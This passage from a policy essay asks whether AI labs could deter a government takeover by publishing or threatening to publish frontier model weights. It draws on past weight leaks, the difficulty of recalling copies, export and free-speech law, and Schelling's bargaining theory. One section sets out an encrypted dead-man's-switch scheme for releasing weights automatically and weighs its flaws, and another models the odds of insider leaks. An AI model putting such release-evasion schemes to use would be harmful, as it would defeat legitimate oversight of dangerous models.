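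How soon that could happen is uncertain. jhallard concedes that the judgment of the last 50 researchers may prove impossible to automate, in which case those 50 would keep enormous influence. OpenAI's data fit the early part of this change, with agents taking over much of the coding and troubleshooting but very little of the planning. A strike by the people who decide what to try next would therefore still hurt, but a strike by the people who keep the experiments running would probably hurt less than it would have a year earlier.

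Forethought objects to a single western project partly because it worries that fewer independent people would have the technical knowledge to expose wrongdoing. Automating most of the jobs inside the project would reduce their number further.

Waiting therefore has both an advantage and a drawback for someone considering publishing weights to frustrate a takeover. Publishing a later model would give outsiders more of the lab's know-how, but that model would also make it easier for the government to run the lab without the employees who object.

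## Whether published or leaked weights can be recalled

Outsiders benefit from a published model only while they can keep copies and find somewhere to run them. A government that was too late to stop publication could try to erase the copies or make the model hard to use. Meta tried to stop the spread of a leaked model in 2023 and failed. Limiting use is more realistic than erasing copies, because most people depend on websites, cloud companies and employers that obey the law.

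### The Llama leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced Llama, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. Recipients had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

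On March 3, a week after Meta announced Llama, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day, somebody suggested on Llama's GitHub page that Meta add the link to the official documentation. The link led to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so no single company can delete it.

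On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did. On March 20, Meta sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub (2023) removed all 403 versions of the project containing the script, including other users' copies, but this had no effect on the torrents.

The leaker was probably someone outside Meta. Futurism, citing Vice, considered somebody with early access the most likely source, and Meta had already given the weights to people at outside institutions. The leak is evidence of what can happen when a developer hands out copies, but it does not show that a lab's own staff will leak them.

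Within about a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions of the model on a laptop. Stanford researchers cheaply fine-tuned the smallest version into Alpaca, which followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. As academics, they could get the weights from Meta legitimately, so not all of this work depended on the leak, but the leak let anyone with the torrent use the tools.

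In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, criticising Meta's safeguards and asking how the company had assessed the risks before releasing Llama. On July 18, Meta released Llama 2 and made its weights available outside academia and for many commercial uses. The leak may not have caused this change, since Meta had described even the restricted release as "further democratizing access" to AI research.

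The leaked model was soon out of date. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the torrent appeared, and Meta replaced the leaked model with Llama 2 within five months. The leak ended Meta's exclusive control of one generation but did not stop it from training the next.

### Mistral, Microsoft and the difficulty of erasing every copy

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Some users suspected that Mistral, a French developer known for releasing models without announcement, had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 for a few customers. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral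 becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. Mensch did not demand its removal from Hugging Face, but suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy of the weights leaked, and this may deter other customers from leaking theirs, but it cannot recall the leaked copy.

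In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported at the time that people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again. These users had a good claim to be acting legally, because the researchers had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable.

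If an employee leaked a lab's weights, a government that later acquired the lab would also acquire its legal claims and could send takedown notices, as Meta did. However, it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all, since a computer sets them automatically. If the lab had published the weights itself under an irrevocable licence, the government would inherit that commitment and would need some other legal basis for removing copies.

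Erasing a model is difficult because a single surviving copy can be used to make more. Suppose 1,000 people have the weights, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting them on request. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only 20 holders, it is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. A recall might therefore work if only a few known recipients had the weights, but it would have almost no chance after many people had downloaded them.

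### Leaks from inside a lab

The Llama and Miqu cases are poor evidence about lab employees, who would have the strongest reasons to leak during a takeover. An employee might think that a state monopoly on advanced AI is more dangerous than a public model. Someone who expected officials to restrict access to the weights might also feel they had to act before they lost the chance. Others might be angry about losing their shares.

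Employees also have strong reasons not to leak the weights. The alignment researchers, whom jhallard expects to resign first, are probably the most worried about what criminals would do with a public model. An employee who leaks the weights risks prison, unlike one who resigns, and cannot undo the leak if it proves to be a mistake.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. If 200 people could copy them and each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. With 15 people it would be 7 percent. The 0.5 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, although a takeover that outraged one employee would probably outrage others. But a lab can greatly reduce the risk by limiting access, even if it doesn't know which employees are loyal.

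Leaking a closed model is probably harder now than leaking Llama was in 2023. Meta and Mistral sent their weights to outside researchers or customers, which closed labs do not normally do. The files are also larger. The biggest leaked Llama model took up about 130 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 takes up twelve times as much. In November 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that closed developers were investing "vast resources" to prevent the theft or export of their weights (CNAS 2024). Those efforts may not have succeeded, and Aschenbrenner's warning about lab security dates from the same year.

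After a takeover, secrecy rules could make leaks less likely by bringing heavier criminal penalties and reducing the number of lab employees with access. But officials might want copies for several agencies and contractors, as Los Alamos wanted one of o3, and every new site would add people who could leak. In meetings with three leading AI companies, officials from China's Commerce Ministry raised the idea of making leaks and theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

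### Making a public model hard to use

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government can restrict a dangerous model even after its weights are public. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants safety reviews backed by a ban on models that fail. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's statement of the usual objection, that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

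MacCarthy replies that users still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of them. He says the model would go underground and ordinary companies would avoid it. He points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

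This argument is convincing for ordinary companies. A bank or hospital would not run a banned model just because it could download one. Llama's licence alone had a similar effect. In April 2023, Together AI began to rebuild Llama's training dataset, about 1.2 trillion tokens in its first version, partly because businesses could not legally use Llama.

MacCarthy's argument is weaker for determined users. Copyright law has not stopped people from downloading films through torrents, which is also how Llama spread. A small group also doesn't need Amazon's servers, because eight modern chips can run a model as large as Kimi K3. A ban would therefore mostly stop people who were unlikely to misuse the model. That would be enough for a government trying to protect a merged lab's revenue, but not for one worried about terrorism.

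He accepts that American law cannot easily reach data centres and customers abroad, and he hopes for cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child-abuse networks and scam centres. He expects such cooperation to work where the two countries share a clear and narrow interest. China might well help suppress a model that could design pandemic viruses, but it would have little reason to help the United States regain exclusive use of a model that Chinese companies wanted for themselves.

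*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied "at the right chokepoints". *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that computing hardware is the best chokepoint and that the exchange of information should stay largely free.

### The debate over bans in 2026

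American officials considered several restrictions in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a platform designed to evade detection and of relying on export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation that amounted to theft. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that the administration was weighing security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models.

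These measures would affect a published model in different ways. The Entity List restricts what American firms may supply to a listed company, often by requiring a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology for its next model, but would not by itself stop anyone from running K3. Financial sanctions would probably worry American hosts and cloud companies more, since sanctions can prohibit dealings with the developer. An executive order could cover users directly if the president had the legal authority.

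Most of this debate was about Chinese models and commercial competition. CNAS (2026), for example, published an argument that the spread of Chinese models among American firms was displacing American open-source developers. A ban based on a model's country of origin would not cover weights that an American lab had published to avoid a takeover. To cover those, officials would need a rule based on what the model could do or on whether its developer had permission to release it.

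By August the administration had apparently left open-weight models out of its new voluntary safety review. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. He calls the review voluntary "in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about export controls. If open-weight models are exempt, a lab could avoid official scrutiny of a model by publishing it. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during testing. Meta could still release the weights of the next version, 1.2, without the review.

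### Export law and published weights

US export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public. The Biden administration followed this principle in its January 2025 AI rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted weights that developers had published. According to Nobel and colleagues, the administration judged that open research was America's main advantage and that restricting it would do more harm than letting the models spread. The policy also assumed that open models were less capable than closed ones, which would no longer be true if a lab published the leading model.

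The exemption let developers avoid the controls by publishing their weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls it an "escape hatch" for countries to which the rule gave only limited access to American technology. If such a country trained an advanced model on American chips, the weights came under US export control unless the developer made them public. CSIS was writing about foreign states that wanted independence from Washington, but an American lab would have had the same legal incentive to publish. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the system.

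The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and according to Cheung and Wang nothing had replaced it by August 2026. They conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That seems too strong for closed models, because the Commerce Department told Anthropic in its June order that it needed a licence to make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person.

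It is unclear whether such an order could stop a company from publishing. The company could argue that the export rules don't cover published weights. The department could answer that posting them online is itself an unlicensed export, since foreigners can download them. The department could also try to narrow the exemption for published material to exclude weights, as it did in 2020 when it kept control of certain computer files for making guns even if they were posted online.

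A general ban on exporting open weights would also restrict sharing them inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there counts as an export to that person's country. Nobel and colleagues warn that such a ban would cover any project with foreign collaborators. It would in effect outlaw open publication, even for American users, because people everywhere can use GitHub and Hugging Face.

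In January 2025 Senator Hawley introduced a bill, widely known as the "DeepSeek ban", to cut American AI off from China. Nobel and colleagues consider an import ban of this kind practically unworkable, because the government could hardly control the spread of weights online without highly invasive surveillance or censorship.

### Free speech

Any attempt to stop publication would also raise a First Amendment question, as it did when the government tried to stop *The Progressive*. The closest precedent for software comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal trial court held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. Nobel and colleagues note that these rulings went against an export regime much like the one a ban on open weights would need.

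They also acknowledge that courts might not extend this protection to weights. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but can learn almost nothing from a file of a trillion numbers until a computer runs it. A judge could therefore treat weights as more like a machine than a text. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case.

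A company that published its own model would have a much better free-speech argument than an employee who published it without permission. The employee would face claims for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, which do not depend on any special rule about AI. If the government already owned the lab, it could keep the next model private by deciding not to release it, without needing to restrict anyone's speech.

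### Requiring permission before release

A company does not currently need federal permission to publish its own weights, generally speaking, except under individual orders like the one in June. Some of the bills pending in Congress in late 2026 would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under such a law, directors who approved an unlicensed last-minute release would knowingly break the law, and officials could ask a court to stop the release as soon as they learned of it. Hosts and business users would also know that they were handling an illegal model.

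A law requiring a licence to release weights would probably prevent more company releases than leaks. A company has lenders, shareholders and executives who would face the consequences of an unlicensed release, and most of them would probably refuse to allow one. The law would do little more to deter a lone employee who was already willing to steal the weights. If a company did publish without a licence, the weights would still spread.

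Approval might come in degrees. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A model that a lab rushed to release before a takeover could hardly meet that standard.

China may adopt a tiered system for open-source technology. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed one at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. Under his proposal, developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology affecting national security would normally stay closed. In July the Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI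 Open?* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* says Beijing could undoubtedly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means.

Beijing has so far had reasons to allow open releases. Open weights let Chinese ministries and armed forces run models offline on secret data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. A senior engineer at Z.AI also told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This is close to the one-generation argument, and it comes from an employee of a company that publishes its weights.

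On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Most AI technology would remain free to export, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would exempt anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

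The January 2025 American rule made the same exception for published weights. Even the Chinese government, which has extensive control over the internet at home, has not proposed recalling models like Kimi K3 from the rest of the world.

Future Chinese releases are less certain. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October), Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's longtime support for open weights. If Beijing kept its best new models closed, a frontier model published by an American lab would have fewer open competitors, and outsiders would depend on it for longer.

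## Whether a threat to publish would deter a government

Published weights are very hard to recall, so a lab might hope to protect itself by threatening to publish. If officials believed that a takeover would put the lab's best model on the internet, they might leave the company alone, and the lab would not have to release anything. No lab is known to have made this threat, and jhallard does not consider it in a long account of how a lab and the government might fight over control. We can therefore only infer how well it would work, mostly from a theory of bargaining much older than the AI industry.

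### Schelling on threats

In graduate school, the economist Thomas Schelling had the idea that negotiators can gain power by giving up some of their own choices. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he kept seeing evidence for it during the five years he spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Schelling (1980) notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people sometimes threaten only what they would want to do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. Threatening to do something that would hurt oneself is harder. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour doesn't want to strike, and will want to even less once the employer has refused. The employer knows this and may ignore the threat.

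The solution is to make backing down impossible, or at least very damaging. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a bad outcome, like a driver who sees that an oncoming car can no longer stop.

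Researchers' threats to resign, on which jhallard relies, are easy to believe because someone who objects to working for the state would want to leave anyway. A threat to publish, like the union's threat, is harder to believe because publishing can't prevent a takeover that has already begun, and the lab would have to decide whether to hurt itself with no benefit.

### What publication would take from the state

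Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of a lab is worth 100 to the state and that the state would lose 40 by consolidating. The 100 includes the value of being the only owner of the current model, which publication would destroy.

| | Sole possession worth 30 | Sole possession worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | 100 | 100 |
| Value left after publication | 70 | 20 |
| Cost of consolidation | 40 | 40 |
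| Net gain if the lab publishes | 30 | −20 |
| Effect of a believed threat | The state proceeds | The state holds back |

If sole possession is worth 30, the state proceeds with the takeover even if it is certain that the lab will publish. If sole possession is worth 80, the state prefers no takeover to a takeover followed by publication, so the threat can work.

A government that wants to set the pace of AI development, or to stay ahead militarily for years, probably fits the 30 case, because most of what it wants would come from later training runs. A government that agreed with Schneier and Sanders would value sole possession even less. They point out that open-source and Chinese competitors already give away the kinds of models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

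The 80 case fits a government that wants to keep one dangerous capability, such as designing a pandemic virus, from everyone else, or one that thinks the current model could win a war or build its own successors. So the threat works best on the officials who most fear a release, but they also have the most reason to take away the lab's means of publishing.

The threat would work only if officials thought the lab was likely to carry it out. If they think the lab would publish with probability p, then in the 80 case they expect a takeover to bring 60 − 80p. That is positive when p is below 75 percent, so the threat would fail if officials thought there was an even chance the lab would publish.

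The table leaves out harm to the public. If officials expected criminals and hostile states to do 35 worth of damage with the published model, a takeover would be a mistake even in the 30 case, since 70 − 40 − 35 is −5. But then the company would deter the government mainly by endangering bystanders. Its own staff would be less willing to publish, and officials would have a better case for stopping them by force.

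### What the lab would lose

Officials can predict the lab's behaviour by reasoning backwards from its last decision. Suppose the company is worth 100 to its owners if the state leaves it alone. After a takeover, they keep 60, mostly as compensation, if the lab doesn't publish, and only 20 if it does. Once the takeover has begun, the lab therefore chooses not to publish. Officials foresee this, expect the state to gain 60, and go ahead with the takeover, even if publication would have left them worse off.

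The real losses could be enormous. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 after selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, briefly making the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

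The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. If the government bought every share, the market price would be the obvious starting point. If publication reduced the company's $1.5 trillion valuation by a tenth before a court set the compensation, shareholders would lose $150 billion, nearly twice what the company had just raised.

A government might not have to buy every share to control Anthropic. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes two special shares that carry control of the company but no claim to its economic value. One belongs to a company set up for the founders and has 50.1 percent of the votes. The other lets a trust appoint most of the board. By seizing only these two, the government would gain control and might owe far less than Anthropic's market value. Porcaro expects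 lawsuits and thinks a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach.

Ordinary shareholders would then get no payment from the government but would keep their stock. They would still have good reason to oppose publication, because they would own part of a company whose best product anyone could copy.

The same structure makes a threat from Anthropic somewhat easier to believe than one from most listed companies. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue its stated purpose even when that doesn't maximize returns. A small group could therefore decide to publish over investors' objections. But a government that seized the two shares could replace that group and cancel its plan.

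Anthropic also has $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and jeopardize the company's access to computing. If Anthropic published its best model, every cloud company could sell the same product, and Anthropic would still owe the money.

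A lab that published its weights and stayed independent might recover by training a better model, since a model loses most of its market position within a year anyway. The lab would therefore lose less by publishing, but the threat would also worry a state less if it mainly wanted the next model. After a takeover, the state would control that next model, so the lab's former owners could not count on it to make up their losses.

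Executives would also risk prosecution. If the model were export-controlled, officials could treat a public download as an unlicensed export, and wilful breaches of export law can lead to prison.

Anthropic has behaved this year like a company that expects to lose more by escalating than by complying. It refused the Pentagon's demand in February but fought the resulting blacklisting in court. In June it obeyed the export order and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it (Fortune, 2026).

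### What the labs say about open weights

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei stressed that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If Anthropic rushed to release its best model before the authorities could intervene, it would be skipping the tests that its chief executive wants the law to require.

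OpenAI would have a similar problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the government rather than any one company to hold the tools for pacing AI development and decide when to use them, Axios reports. Threatening to publish a frontier model to keep the government out would be hard to reconcile with that position.

The Cairo Review goes further, citing a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. It argues that a lab that withholds a model from the public because it is so good at finding software flaws has already accepted the main premise of state control. If that lab then threatened to publish the model, it would be threatening to do what it had called too dangerous.

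Officials might not take all of these warnings at face value. Axios notes that companies that sell closed models benefit when open ones get more scrutiny. If the warnings are partly commercial, the companies may fear a release less than they say. Still, if a company published its weights after giving such warnings, prosecutors could use them as evidence that it knew the risks.

A threat from Meta would be easier to believe, since Meta has published the weights of many models. But the government would lose little if the model Meta published was less capable than frontier models.

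### Making the threat hard to withdraw

A lab could try to commit itself to publishing by making the release automatic. It would encrypt the weights, store copies in several countries and divide the key among people beyond the government's reach. These people would publish the key if the lab stopped sending them a regular signal. Officials who knew about the arrangement would then have the last chance to prevent publication, by leaving the lab alone.

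For the threat to work, the lab's managers would have to be unable to stop the release. If they could call it off, officials who took over the company could order them to do so, or could keep sending the signal that prevents it. But a system that nobody can stop might publish the weights after a cyberattack or a false report of a seizure. That risk would also weaken the threat, because officials have to believe that leaving the company alone would keep the weights private. If an accidental release seems likely, they have less to lose by taking over.

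They could also pressure the keyholders. In the house example, Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, though betting with many people would make this more expensive. A lab could likewise use many keyholders, but each one would increase the risk of a leak.

A secret commitment to publish wouldn't deter a government, so the lab would have to announce it. Investors would then learn that one misjudgment could give away the company's main product. Anthropic's listing makes such a commitment harder, because a company with public shareholders can't tell only a few trusted backers and officials.

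Committed employees might be able to make the threat without any machinery. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so they can honestly say they cannot accept less. A lab's executives could similarly say they cannot control what angry employees might do with the weights.

However, Anthropic's staff seem inclined to oppose publishing the weights. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun about anxious employees who ask whether the company should stop training better models, even if OpenAI carries on. People with that fear are unlikely to want everyone to have the models. A few colleagues may fear the state more, but executives who warned officials about them would give the government a reason to cut off those employees' access to the weights.

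A lab could also make its threat believable by staking its reputation on it. Schelling notes that this works only if the reputation will matter in future dealings. After a takeover, the old management may never negotiate with the government again. If the lab carried out its threat, other labs would benefit because officials would take their threats more seriously, but the lab that published would bear all the losses.

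If the owners published before any order arrived, deterrence would not depend on the state believing a threat. In the 80 case, the state would then face a takeover that brought 20 and cost 40, and would stay out. But the owners would take a sure loss to prevent a takeover that might never happen. Suppose early publication left them with 50. If they would keep 60 after a takeover, they would do better to wait, however likely a takeover seemed. If they expected to keep only 30, publishing early would be better for them once the chance of a takeover, q, exceeded about 71 percent. Above that point, their expected value from waiting, 100 − 70q, falls below 50.

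Paying owners well would therefore give them less reason to publish early, and a cheap seizure like the one Porcaro describes might give them more. In the 30 case, publishing early would not help them, because the state would take over anyway.

### How a government might respond

Schelling argues that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone has made it. In the 80 case, the state gains 60 if it secures the weights before the lab can publish and loses 20 if it fails. A surprise takeover is therefore worth attempting if its chance of success is better than one in four, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.25 × 60 = 0.75 × 20). A lab that openly prepared an automatic release would give officials a reason to move before the release was ready.

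Officials can also commit themselves to carrying out a threat. For example, once Hegseth's February deadline for Anthropic was public, he could not easily let it pass without acting. If a lab had also been committed to publishing its weights, both sides might have carried out their threats, leaving the state with a damaged company and the weights available to everyone.

A government could respond less drastically by making publication physically difficult. It could require labs to keep weights on computers with no outside connection, have two people approve every copy and let a government monitor check each transfer. Labs already need such measures against foreign spies, so they would struggle to object in public. If the rules worked, the government would not need to guess whether the lab was bluffing.

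Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that American officials are considering whether to restrict open source, limit frontier models to trusted partners, and give intelligence agencies more control over AI policy. The officials have other reasons for considering these measures, but all three would make a threat to publish harder to carry out.

The courts might limit what officials could do before the weights were published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. American judges are usually very suspicious of such bans. An explicit threat would help the government show a judge that the danger was real and that the company intended to cause it.

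State governments might act too. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report commissioned by California's governor recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns when catastrophe is imminent. A company that threatened to release a model it had called dangerous might seem to be creating such an emergency. But a shutdown order would not by itself stop someone from copying the model's weights.

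The US government could also take control gradually, as *Soft Nationalization* predicts, and the lab might then never have a good moment to publish. Schelling recommends a similar tactic to people facing a threat, because a series of small steps may never include one serious enough to trigger it. A lab would look reckless if it published a frontier model because officials had asked for a report, or even for a seat on its board. After enough such steps, the lab might no longer control its own weights.

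The lab could divide its threat in the same way, by releasing an older model each time the government took another step. Schelling suggests that carrying out small threats can make people believe larger ones. Officials would probably believe that the lab was willing to publish a two-year-old model. But they would lose very little if it did, and would learn little about whether it would publish its best model.
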